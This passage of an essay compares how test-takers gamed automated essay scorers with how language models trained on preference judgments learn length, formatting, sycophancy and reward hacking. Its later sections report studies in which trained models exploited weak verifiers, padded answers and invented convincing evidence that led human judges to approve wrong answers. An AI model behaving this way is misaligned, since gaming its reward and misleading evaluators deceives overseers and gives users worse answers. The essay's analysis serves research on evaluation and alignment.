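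Checking e-rater's score against a human rater's is a strong safeguard against nonsense but a weaker one against padding. If e-rater's score is too high by an amount that still counts as close agreement, averaging the two scores leaves half of the excess in the final score. The safeguard also fails if the same padding impresses the human rater.

Other tests relied less on people. *Smart Students, Dumb Algorithms* reports that at least 21 American states used automated scoring for essays in school tests, and that 18 of them had people check a small random share. It also describes how the news site Motherboard tried to repeat Perelman's test in 2019 by submitting two BABEL essays to the GRE practice site. Both scored 4 out of 6. A year earlier, Cahill and colleagues had written that ETS was adding the detector to e-rater, and had suggested giving flagged essays a 0 when no human rater was available.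 Either the detector wasn't running on the practice site or it missed both essays.

### Simulating a strategy before candidates use it

A testing company would rather find these weaknesses before a program goes into use than read about them afterwards. Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, proposed a general method for doing this and demonstrated it on programs that score short answers. The developer writes code that imitates a gaming strategy, applies it to real responses and scores them again. The ETS patent by Higgins and colleagues defines the result as the average change in score, or score lift:

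lift = (1/N) × Σ [score(altered response i) − score(original response i)]

N is the number of responses. The patent also describes a search for the combination of strategies with the largest lift. In the earlier example, the inventors tried three levels of repetition, three amounts of wording from the question and six amounts of academic vocabulary, which gives 54 versions of each answer. When there are too many combinations to try, the search can skip unpromising ones. For example, if four repetitions score lower than three, it doesn't try five.

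The method searches for ways to fool the software, like a challenge test, and also averages the results, as an experiment would. But it covers only strategies that someone has already thought of, and no combination of strategies in the patent's example would have produced a BABEL essay.

The lift also doesn't show how many candidates will use the strategy. If one candidate in fifty used a strategy that added a full point, the average score would rise by only 0.02, too little to notice.

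Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems*, tested a program that marks short answers in medical exams, such as a diagnosis, by finding the most similar answer that a person has already marked. It was almost as accurate as human markers on real answers. To simulate different strategies for fooling it, the researchers gave it thousands of made-up answers that should have been marked wrong. They then added similar answers to its training data to improve it. They also asked GPT-4 to mark 100 answers of each type.

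| Simulated answer | Accepted before extra training | After training on all three types | After training on the other two types | Accepted by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words copied from the question | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 11% |
| Summary of the patient's case | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 3% |
| Right answer mixed with wrong ones | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% | 1% |

The fourth column is relevant to the dispute about BABEL because it shows whether training against known tricks protects a program from a trick it hasn't seen. The training worked well against summaries and mixed answers but didn't help against copied words. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues conclude that familiarity with known strategies helps a program recognise new ones, but this was true for only two of the three types they tested.

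GPT-4 had different weaknesses. It rejected almost every mixed answer, the type that had fooled the original program most often, but accepted 11 of the 100 answers made of words copied from the question. The original program's rate for that type was 6.1 per cent, and with so few answers the difference may be due to chance. GPT-4 was marking one answer at a time, but content-free answers have also won when LLM judges compared answers.

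## How test-takers were taught to write for the scorer

Candidates learn tricks for raising their scores. The evidence comes from essays written in live tests, candidates' own accounts and testing companies' monitoring. It shows what candidates do, but rarely how much a trick helped, because nobody knows what score a coached candidate would have got without coaching.

### Shell language in GRE essays

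The GRE draws its essay questions from a large pool. One study in the collection edited by Wendler and Bridgeman used essays on 113 issue questions, which ask for an opinion, and 139 argument questions, which ask for an analysis of someone else's reasoning. Any candidate can memorise wording that fits all of these questions, though few could memorise a separate essay for each.

ETS researchers call such wording shell language. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020) reports that they define it as general language that provides a framework for an academic argument but contains nothing relevant to what the test is meant to measure. In the sentence "The argument states that there were grizzly bears in Labrador", "The argument states that" is shell language and the rest is a claim.

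*System and Method for Identifying Organizational Elements in Argumentative or Persuasive Discourse*, an ETS patent (Madnani, Heilman and colleagues, 2015), describes a program that labels each word of an essay as shell or not. One part looks for 25 patterns taken from essays that people had marked up. One pattern covers "I cannot totally agree with the speaker", "I would strongly disagree with the author" and many similar phrases. The other part estimates the probability that a word is shell from its neighbours, its frequency and how many different essay questions candidates have used it to answer, a number that is high for "argument" and very low for "grizzly".

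Madnani also worked on the main study of shell in live GRE essays, so that study probably used this program or a similar one. In *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013) ran their detector on more than 200,000 essays and checked its results against the judgment of two scoring experts. They then used it to choose essays for rescoring and found no evidence that shell had affected the original scores. The new scores were lower, which they attributed to leniency in the original scoring.

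This is reassuring about human raters, who determined all reported GRE scores at the time, but not about e-rater. Even for human raters, rescoring would miss any undeserved credit that the new raters also gave.

Raters say they ignore shell. For *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, Ramineni and Williamson (2018) had experts review GRE essays. TOEFL Resources, a blog for English teachers, quotes their findings at length in *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*. The raters said ETS had trained them to be neutral towards shell and to look for original ideas beyond it. Some thought a clever candidate could use shell to improve an essay's structure without making it less original.

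E-rater had no such training, and Ramineni and Williamson suggest that it "may be overscoring" essays with a lot of shell. This is likely, because memorised sentences add length, supply an introduction and conclusion, and can contain rare words and few mistakes, all of which raise e-rater's score.

### The gaps between e-rater and human raters

If e-rater overscores memorised text, it should give higher scores than people do to groups of candidates who memorise a lot of it. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, found one such group. On issue questions, e-rater gave candidates from mainland China an average of 3.74, while human raters gave them 3.29. Perelman reports the gap as a d of 0.60. (He also calls it more than half a point, but it is more than half a standard deviation.)

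A later ETS analysis of issue essays from 2009 and 2010 found a gap of the same size in points:

| Candidates | Essays | Human average | E-rater average | E-rater minus human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 | +0.45 |
| India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 | +0.07 |
| South Korea | 1,008 | 2.81 | 2.84 | +0.03 |
| Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.03 |
| White | 56,058 | 4.00 | 3.97 | −0.03 |
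| African American | 6,263 | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.07 |

Bridgeman and his co-authors suggested that the gap might be explained by coaching schools in mainland China, which encouraged students to memorise large chunks of generic, grammatically correct text. Human raters would mark such text down for being off topic, but e-rater would not detect the problem.

The result for Taiwan supports this explanation, because e-rater did not overscore candidates there, even though they share a language with those on the mainland. Bridgeman and his co-authors also noted that the mainland gap was smaller on argument questions, where memorised text is harder to fit in. But the raters in Ramineni and Williamson's study found shell common in Chinese candidates' essays "particularly for argument", which weakens this second piece of evidence.

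Evidence from South Korea also suggests that coaching with templates does not produce a large gap between machine and human scores everywhere. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of Korean cram schools by S. Kim (2021) and J. Kim (2023) among the research on how common memorised templates are in English tests. Yet on the GRE, e-rater's average score for Korean candidates was only 0.03 points above the human average. The cram schools may have taught different students, since S. Kim's study was about the TOEFL. On that test, according to TOEFL Resources, an older study found that e-rater scored Korean candidates somewhat higher than people did.

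Another explanation doesn't involve memorised text. Ramineni, Williamson and Weng (2014), in *Understanding Average Score Differences Between e-rater and Humans for Demographic-Based Groups*, found that e-rater penalised language errors too little and overvalued long essays. Issue essays from mainland China were longer than average and had more errors, higher organisation scores and more sophisticated words. The human raters seemed to follow conditional rules, while e-rater adds up weighted features. For example, raters might never give more than a 3 to an essay with frequent grammatical errors. E-rater would subtract points for the errors but add points for length and organisation, so a long essay with many errors could get a 4.

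Perelman proposes a similar explanation based on the kinds of error software can detect. He cites research in which Criterion, the classroom version of e-rater, found only about 40 per cent of article errors and 25 per cent of preposition errors. Mandarin has no articles, so its speakers may make many mistakes that the program misses. But Mandarin speakers in Taiwan should then have benefited as well, and they didn't.

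Perelman's argument is more useful for explaining the opposite gap, where e-rater gives a group lower scores than human raters do. On argument questions, African American candidates averaged 3.3 from human raters and 3.1 from e-rater. Perelman notes that e-rater is good at detecting non-standard verb forms, which are common in some African American varieties of English. If human raters penalise these forms less than e-rater does, that would produce a gap even if no one had tried to influence the score. Perelman did not test this explanation.

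A gap means that e-rater and human raters weight some feature differently and that the feature is more or less common in one group's essays. It doesn't identify the feature or show which scorer is right, so neither gap proves gaming. Researchers could test the coaching explanation by comparing coached and uncoached candidates from mainland China who had the same human scores, or by removing the shell from a sample of essays and having e-rater score them again.

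The mainland gap had little effect on reported scores when ETS discovered it, because ETS used e-rater's score only to decide whether an essay needed a second human rater. The gap was one reason ETS's researchers recommended this over averaging. Under the averaging rule that ETS described by 2020, however, an extra 0.45 points from e-rater would add about 0.2 to the final score. Perelman asked whether the newer version of e-rater still had the gap, and ETS's paper on the BABEL detector did not report scores by nationality.

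### What candidates said about their strategies

For *Test-takers have a say*, Zhang, Hoang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 16 people who had taken English tests and collected 99 valid survey responses in late 2022. They compared two tests scored by software, the Pearson Test of English (PTE) and the Duolingo English Test, with IELTS and TOEFL, which were scored mainly by human raters. About 55 per cent of respondents who had taken a software-scored test admitted to using strategies to raise their scores, compared with 7 per cent for the human-scored tests.

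I doubt the difference is that large. Only 28 respondents had taken the PTE and nine the Duolingo test, and no whole number of people out of 37 or fewer gives the paper's figure of 55.36 per cent. It may be an average of the two tests' percentages, in which case the nine Duolingo candidates counted as much as the 28 PTE candidates. The interviews also suggest a smaller difference, since ten of the 16 interviewees mentioned essay templates for software-scored tests and eight for human-scored ones.

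The interviews give more detail on how the strategies differed. In speaking tests scored by software, candidates repeated themselves to avoid falling silent, left slips of the tongue uncorrected, and strung keywords together without worrying about grammar. For tests scored by people, five interviewees mentioned writing as much as the word limit allowed. Candidates evidently believed that human raters reward length and that software rewards fluency. They were less confident about fooling human raters, and one warned that a rater who recognised a strategy might lower the score.

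Candidates learned these strategies from language schools, friends and websites. One said, "I enrolled in a crash course simply to learn how to trick AI", and would have dropped the course if it had not taught the tricks. Another interviewee, an English tutor, regularly took the tests to check that the strategies worked.

The PTE cost about $235 and results took up to two days, so even a dedicated tutor could try only a few variations, far fewer than a policy tries in training.

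### Templates in the Pearson Test of English

The best record of how candidates and a scoring company respond to each other comes from Pearson, which runs the PTE. Samant and colleagues, who did their research there, describe templates as fixed texts with gaps for the topic. They print one they found online, which begins "One of the most conspicuous trends of today's world is a colossal upsurge" and later mentions "a myriad of concerns" and several unspecified benefits.

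By my count, this template has 226 fixed words and only four gaps. If a candidate puts five words in each gap, 92 per cent of the essay is memorised. The candidate only needs to understand the question well enough to name its subject four times. The template contains mistakes, such as the phrase "such an essential attributes", but it has the linking words, varied sentences and advanced vocabulary that an essay scorer tends to reward.

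Human raters often miss a template the first time they see it. The essay may be vague, but so are many honest essays, and Samant and colleagues report that raters usually give the candidate the benefit of the doubt. A rater realises that the earlier essays came from a template only after seeing nearly the same wording several times, and by then has already scored them.

Teachers noticed something similar long before automated scoring was common. Perelman quotes a 1983 account of placement essays at Brooklyn College in which readers found that a whole batch of papers used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order in paragraph after paragraph. The pattern was obvious because the papers arrived together.

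Preference labellers are in the same position as an essay rater who sees a template for the first time. A stock opening or a neat closing summary can look thoughtful in one answer, and a labeller who sees only a few of a model's answers may not know that the model writes the same thing for everyone. The policy would then learn a template even if each label were reasonable.

Even when raters look for templates, they disagree about how much memorised text is too much. In one of Pearson's exercises, two readers each judged 4,000 responses and agreed on 77 per cent of them, for a kappa of only 0.45. Of the 1,141 responses in which the first reader saw no template, the second reader saw one in 443. Many candidates combine memorised sentences with their own, so readers who must give a yes-or-no label have to choose a threshold.

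### Pearson's detector and the coaches' response

Samant and colleagues built their detector around a list of known templates. They split the templates into smaller pieces so that the detector could recognise an essay assembled from several of them. The program slides a short window along the essay to find close matches to the templates and to the question. It then counts the words that match neither, which it treats as the candidate's own. A random forest uses the number and percentage of matching and non-matching words to classify the essay as heavily reliant on a template or not. Pearson can add a new template to the list without retraining the model.

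Human readers had judged 55 of the 106 responses in the test set to be heavily templated. The detector flagged 32 of these, so its recall was 58 per cent. It flagged none of the other 51, so its precision was 100 per cent. Samant and colleagues wanted high precision because a false alarm could penalise an honest candidate. Some of the responses it missed used templates that weren't on the list, and others had too little memorised text for a confident classification.

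The detector was right about all 32 essays it flagged, but it could still make mistakes in a test with many thousands of candidates. With no false alarms among 51 essays, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. Precision also depends on the share of templated essays, which was about half in the test set. If the share were 5 per cent among all candidates and the detector wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the rest, it would correctly flag 29 essays in every thousand and wrongly flag 19, giving a precision of about 60 per cent. Pearson reduces this risk by adjusting the detector on recent responses and having people check a sample of those it flags.

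After Pearson released the first version, the detection rate fell steadily. Pearson's staff suspected that candidates had switched to new templates rather than stopped using them. Recent responses and social media confirmed this. Influencers and forum users were telling candidates that the algorithm had changed and that the PTE had banned templates.

Pearson added templates from the internet to its list and developed ways to discover others automatically. Each new release raised the detection rate, which fell again as coaches changed their advice. Samant and colleagues compare this to spam filtering, where senders change their messages to get past each filter. They removed the dates and percentages from their published chart, so readers can't tell how quickly the coaches adapted or how much each release helped.

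A high score on an old test set would have hidden all of this, because the detector could keep its 100 per cent precision and 58 per cent recall on the same 106 essays for years while catching fewer and fewer of the templates that candidates were using. For the GRE, ETS developed software that looks for essays very similar to those of other candidates. This method doesn't need a list of known templates, but it works only if at least two candidates use the same one.

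Samant and colleagues are encouraged by a later change in the coaching. In online videos, coaches increasingly warned candidates that a template alone would not earn a high score, and told them to write about the question, fill the template's gaps with more than single words and avoid language errors. Candidates who follow this advice have to use some English, which the test is supposed to measure.

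The improvement may be smaller than it sounds. Samant and colleagues give no count of the videos and no evidence that candidates' writing improved. Longer insertions also make a template harder to detect. If a candidate adds 100 words to the template described above, the memorised share falls from 92 to 69 per cent, though all 226 memorised words remain. The advice could help a candidate write a better essay, avoid the detector, or both. Comparing human scores for essays from before and after the change, with the template wording removed, would help show which.

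### Keywords in an online school

Students can work out how a simple scorer operates without professional coaching. In *These Students Figured Out Their Tests Were Graded by AI* (2020), Monica Chin of The Verge described a 12-year-old taking history lessons on Edgenuity, an online teaching platform. He got 50 out of 100 for a short written answer almost as soon as he submitted it. His mother, a history professor, realised that no person could have read it so quickly, and they guessed that the software was looking for keywords.

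He began to write two proper sentences followed by a list of words that might be relevant, and got full marks. According to Edgenuity's help pages, answers to some questions received 0 per cent if they contained no keywords and 100 per cent if they contained at least one. The company said its scores were meant to guide teachers, who could change them.

This family's experience shows how little information a student needs to find a trick when scores arrive immediately, though a single case doesn't show how common the trick was. PTE candidates had to pay and wait for each result, while this student could learn from every assignment. He also had little reason to write the rest of the answer properly, because two sentences and a list had already earned the maximum score.

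### Llama 4 and the chatbot leaderboard

AI developers are also in the test-taker's position. LMArena publicly ranks models by visitors' votes on anonymous answers. A high rank brings publicity, so developers have a reason to give voters what they like, such as the headings, lists and bold type that Movva and colleagues identified.

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 and advertised that one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena, which put it in second place. The score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had optimised for conversation, not the version that developers could download. Meta's announcement called the ranked version experimental, but many readers missed this or did not realise how much the two versions differed.

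LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could read the answers. The experimental version tended to write long, chatty answers with many emojis. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference, and changed its own rules. When LMArena tested the public version, it ranked around 32nd.

The drop shows that the experimental version's ranking was a poor guide to the model people could use. It doesn't measure how much style affects rankings, because the two versions may have differed in other ways.

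Meta replied that it routinely experimented with custom versions and that this one was optimised for chat and also did well on LMArena. It added that developers could adapt the public version for their own purposes. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on benchmark test questions. His denial is not relevant to the LMArena result, because a developer can tune a model to voters' taste without seeing any test questions.

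A second concern was how many versions Meta had tried. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private Meta models on LMArena in the months before the release. Testing many versions and publishing only the best result inflates the score even if all the versions are equally good, because some will be lucky with their voters. With 27 equally good versions and independent, normally distributed errors, the best score would be about two standard errors too high on average. LMArena answered that its policy on testing unreleased models was public and that any developer could use it.

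The experimental version of Llama 4 is less clearly a case of gaming than a memorised PTE essay is. Voters saw its answers and preferred them, and some may have found the friendly tone and plentiful detail helpful. A PTE template misrepresents the candidate's English whether or not the rater enjoys reading it. The stronger complaint about Llama 4 is that Meta advertised a ranking earned by a model it had not released.

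## What models learn when they are trained on such judgments

Researchers can give the same prompts to a language model and to a copy saved before training, whereas a coached candidate has no uncoached copy to compare with. Researchers can also train copies of one model on different rewards to see how the reward changes behaviour. Training runs are therefore the closest thing to a controlled experiment on coaching, although most published ones use small models.

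### How optimisation enlarges a bias

The penalty for moving away from the starting model makes it possible to work out which policy would do best overall. In the notation of Lamparth and colleagues, it is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Here x is the prompt and y is one possible answer. π(y|x) is the probability that the optimal policy gives that answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives it. The answer's reward is r(x,y), and β sets the strength of the penalty. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so to get probabilities you divide each result by the sum over all possible answers. Real training only approximates the optimal policy.

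The exponential turns a small bias in the reward into a large change in the policy. If one answer's reward is higher than another's by d, optimisation multiplies the odds in its favour by exp(d/β). In the earlier example, where longer answers were preferred 55 per cent of the time, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 would raise the longer answer's final share from 88 to 98 per cent. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β but doesn't change the ranking of the answers. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers the same way and still produce different policies.

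Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove more generally that optimisation makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour has a positive covariance with exp(r/β) among the starting model's answers. Roughly, a behaviour spreads if it is overrepresented among the highest-reward answers. When optimisation is weak, the change is small for anything the starting model almost always or almost never does. Length and layout vary widely between ordinary answers, so they are easy to amplify.

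When optimisation is strong, a behaviour that lowers the reward on average can still spread if a few of the answers that show it get extremely high rewards.

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. On 30 to 40 per cent of their prompts, public reward models gave higher rewards on average to answers that repeated the user's mistake than to answers that corrected it. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As they drew more answers, the kept answer was sycophantic more often on that 30 to 40 per cent of prompts and less often on the rest, so the reward model determined whether selection increased or reduced sycophancy.

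### Keeping the best of sixteen answers

Drawing N answers and keeping the one with the highest reward is called best-of-N, and it is simple enough to calculate by hand. Suppose that

reward = quality + 0.3 × length

Quality and length are independent and follow normal distributions, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

1. The variance of the reward is 1² + 0.3² = 1.09. Length contributes 0.09 of this, or about 8 per cent.
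2. The standard deviation of the reward is √1.09 = 1.044. The reward's correlation with quality is therefore 1/1.044 = 0.958, and its correlation with length is 0.3/1.044 = 0.287.
3. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean.
4. Multiplying this by each correlation gives the average gain, which is 1.69 standard deviations for quality and 0.51 for length.

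If answers average 300 words with a standard deviation of 100, the kept answers average about 351. Doubling the weight on length to 0.6 gives the last row of this table.

| Weight on length | Length's share of reward variance | Gain in quality | Gain in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.77 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 8% | 1.69 | 0.51 |
| 0.6 | 26% | 1.51 | 0.91 |

A developer who checked only quality would hardly notice the smaller bias, since it reduces the possible gain in quality by 4 per cent. In this example, most of the harm is the extra length.

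The outcome is much worse if the 16 answers are similar in quality, as is likely when they all come from one model. Suppose the standard deviation of quality is only 0.3 and the weight on length is still 0.3. Length then accounts for half the variance in reward. The kept answer is 1.25 standard deviations longer, but its quality rises by only 0.37 on the original scale. A reward model can therefore look almost unbiased on a test set of very good and very bad answers, yet select as much for length as for quality among answers from the same model.

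### Training on length alone

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, did the main early experiments on length. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on three preference datasets, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the usual algorithm for optimising against a reward model. They also trained models on a reward that depended only on length:

reward = 1 − |length/target − 1|

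This reward is highest when an answer reaches a target length, whatever the answer says. The targets ranged from 120 to 250 tokens. Language models then judged each trained model's answers against the starting model's.

| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Average tokens before and after PPO | Wins after training on the learned reward | Wins after training on length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
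| WebGPT | People | 100 → 230 | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | Users' votes | 203 → 257 | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | Generated automatically | 59 → 94 | 63% | 64% |

Another of the researchers' tests suggests that the judges weren't simply rewarding length. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the starting WebGPT model, these averaged 141 tokens and won only 48 per cent of the time. The model trained on length won 56 per cent with an average of 118 tokens, so it must have changed in some other way too. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the trained model had to reach the target by being more descriptive. When they removed the penalty, answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53 per cent.

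The experiment shows that a higher win rate is poor evidence that a policy has learned anything about quality from a reward model, because a reward with no information about quality did equally well. It doesn't show that the improvement was only padding.

To see how much of the increase in reward came from length, the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training. On WebGPT, only 2 per cent of the increase remained, but this figure is uncertain because few answers from the two models were similar in length. In a run with a stronger penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, 15 per cent remained. On Stack Exchange, more than half of the increase remained.

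The WebGPT labels had shown little sign of this. People had chosen the longer answer in 55.7 per cent of pairs, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of .72 with length. These figures are compatible because much of the variation in people's choices was probably noise, which a reward model can't predict, and length can dominate the small part that it does learn. Keeping the best of 16 answers under such a reward model would increase length by about 1.3 standard deviations, by the calculation in the previous example.

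### Wrong answers that people approve

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a language model to score higher on a reward model also makes it better at misleading people. One of their models answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote short programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. The table shows how often they approved incorrect answers and programs.

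| Task and training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained for this task | 41% | 65% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 47% | 70% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 30% | 48% |

The model was barely more accurate after training, but its arguments were more consistent and the evidence it invented was more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

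These results are well known, but the set-up had serious faults. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it had cut the stories so short that, by their estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of them lacked the information the policy needed to answer correctly. The reward model did not see the story, so, like an essay rater who has never read the novel the essay is about, it could score an argument only on whether it sounded right.

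Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, this time using the full stories and a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the policy learned little, though its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most, but perhaps not all, of the difference in what the policy learned.

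The replication covered only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations, so it is unclear whether people would still approve more wrong answers. The original percentages are a poor estimate of the effect of ordinary preference training. They are more relevant to cases where the judge can't check the content, such as a crowdworker comparing two answers about a rare disease.

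### Lists, bold type and punctuation

Researchers have studied length so much partly because it is easy to measure. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did a similar experiment on layout in *From Lists to Emojis*. They removed every pair containing a list from a preference dataset, leaving about 71,600 pairs. They then added a few pairs of answers that differed only in layout and labelled the one with a list as better.

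A reward model trained without these extra pairs preferred the list 51 per cent of the time. Adding about 100 of them, equal to 0.14 per cent of the dataset, raised this to 71.5 per cent, and adding enough to equal 0.7 per cent raised it to 77.5 per cent. The extra pairs were unusually effective because the list was the only thing in them that explained the label, and no other pair contradicted them. A hundred ordinary pairs in which the better answer happened to have a list would presumably have much less effect.

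The researchers then trained policies on these reward models, and the policies used more lists and bold type. The increase was larger when the reward model scored new answers that the policy wrote during training. One round of this training on 20,000 prompts led to about as much of this formatting as training once on a fixed set of answers to 60,000 prompts, and further rounds led to more.

Some researchers still reward surface features on purpose, as Page's program did when it counted commas. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained on a reward that included length and punctuation. Over about 160 updates, the average reward rose from near its minimum of 0.01 to about 0.5, and the explanations became longer. This rise shows that the model learned to produce the rewarded features, but it doesn't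 show that the explanations became more useful to patients.

### Training against a rubric

A rubric should make training safer because a developer can list what a good answer needs instead of relying on an overall impression. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical and scientific questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Each question had its own criteria. They used a language model, called the verifier, to judge whether an answer met each one, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. They checked the results with three stronger models that were not used in training.

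A policy trained with a weak verifier learned to exploit the verifier's mistakes. In the first stage of training on medical questions, the three stronger models unanimously rejected 39 per cent of the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit, and by the end of training they rejected 65 per cent. The weak verifier often accepted half of a two-part requirement, or gave credit to answers that were on topic but didn't make the required point. A stronger verifier made about a seventh as many of these errors, and its error rate did not rise during training.

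Better verification did not change the fact that the rubrics mostly reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation. These presence criteria made up 90.2 per cent of the total weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content made up 8.6 per cent. During training on medical questions, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of other criteria they met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent.

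Among answers to the same question at different stages of training, length had a correlation of .525 with meeting presence criteria and almost exactly zero with meeting the other criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this doesn't prove the rubrics made the answers longer, since they did not train a comparison model on rubrics with different weights.

Scores can also correlate with length when the verifier doesn't reward length itself. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with correlations between .60 and .74. But one group of models wrote answers 2.3 times as long as another's, and their average scores differed by less than 0.01. The judges seemed to be rewarding the number of criteria an answer covered. If the same is true of the medical rubrics, the policy grew wordier because mentioning more could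 raise its score, while leaving things out rarely helped. The Edgenuity student who listed keywords after two proper sentences was responding to a similar scoring rule.

The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor. The share of these criteria met rose from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent. The policy can add the same disclaimer to almost any medical answer, just as a test-taker can reuse a sentence from a PTE template.

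Whether the trained model's answers were better overall depends on how one judges them. The three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of the medical questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model's on 78.4 per cent when they judged without it. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, explain the difference.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
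|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The instructions for judging without the rubric probably contributed to this result, because they required judges to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. An answer with three times as many claims and the same error rate would therefore get a lower mark for correctness. This may have happened here, since meeting presence criteria was associated with more false claims but not with a higher proportion of them. But the number of false claims matters to a patient as well as the proportion, and the fall in conciseness is too large for the instructions alone to explain.

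The result was milder on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians. Three-quarters of the rubric weight is on criteria that check whether a response contains something. The trained model scored higher on the rubric, but judges without a rubric rated it only 0.24 points lower overall.

### Runs in which answers became shorter

Training with rubrics can also shorten answers. *Health-SCORE* (2026) used rubrics to train a model on health questions, and the average answer fell from 683 to 364 tokens, or to 425 with human-written rubrics. The researchers warn, however, that a short answer can also exploit a rubric.

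*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) describes models that drifted toward very short or very long responses on the same task, depending on how they were rewarded. A model trained with a standard method, which rewarded it mainly for a correct final answer, eventually wrote almost nothing except that answer. A model trained on rubrics without a length penalty wrote longer and longer responses with no matching gain in accuracy. Adding the penalty kept length stable, though penalties can have side effects.

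The training method and the choice of questions can also change answer length. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that one model's answers became much shorter when it trained on one dataset, but longer when the researchers added a second dataset of mathematics problems. It also notes that some training formulas favour particular lengths whatever the reward. Longer answers after training are therefore not enough to show that the judges rewarded length. The experiments on list-biased reward models and on the length-only reward are stronger evidence because the researchers controlled what the reward favoured.

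### Small open models and deployed chatbots

Most of these experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but deployed chatbots are often much larger. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the run with the weak verifier on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. As before, the share of newly credited criteria that the stronger models rejected began near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points. This suggests that the problem doesn't disappear with size, though the range of sizes is modest and the result concerns the verifier's mistakes, not length. Because their computing power was limited, they also trained only one model in each setting, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

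The optimal-policy formula applies to a model of any size, so a larger policy should also move towards responses with higher reward. It is harder to predict how much of that movement will go into length or layout. A more capable model may be able to write better answers, in which case padding would account for less of the increase in its reward. The repeated story experiment is consistent with this, since accuracy rose once the model had the information it needed. But a more capable model may also find weaknesses in the judge that a small one would miss.

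The lengths and percentages from small models are poor estimates for a deployed chatbot, because deployed chatbots also go through other kinds of training, and their developers use private reward models and can correct for length before release. The experimental Llama 4 has the style you would expect from the small experiments if a model were optimised for voters' preferences, but Meta did not publish enough about its training to confirm the cause. A developer can measure the effect of preference training directly by comparing its model's answers to the same prompts before and after, but outsiders usually have access only to the finished version of most commercial chatbots.

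## Changes to the labelling procedure

A developer can try to keep length and layout from influencing its preference labels by changing how it collects them. Testing companies have worked on their scoring procedures for decades, because a candidate's mark shouldn't depend on which rater reads the essay. Most of their safeguards make raters agree with each other or with experts, so they work poorly against a bias that raters and experts share.

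Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, point out that testing companies use large pools of highly trained raters, many of whom have done the work for years. AI developers often hire small groups through crowdsourcing sites or for short projects, so a few unusual raters can noticeably affect the labels. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish studied ratings of AI-written summaries and found that pairs of raters reached a quadratic weighted kappa of only .31 to .50, partly because most summaries received high marks.

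### Stated lengths

A narrow length range leaves little room for padding, as a word limit does in coursework. Fleckenstein and colleagues recommend that teachers say what length they expect, because the right length depends on the task.

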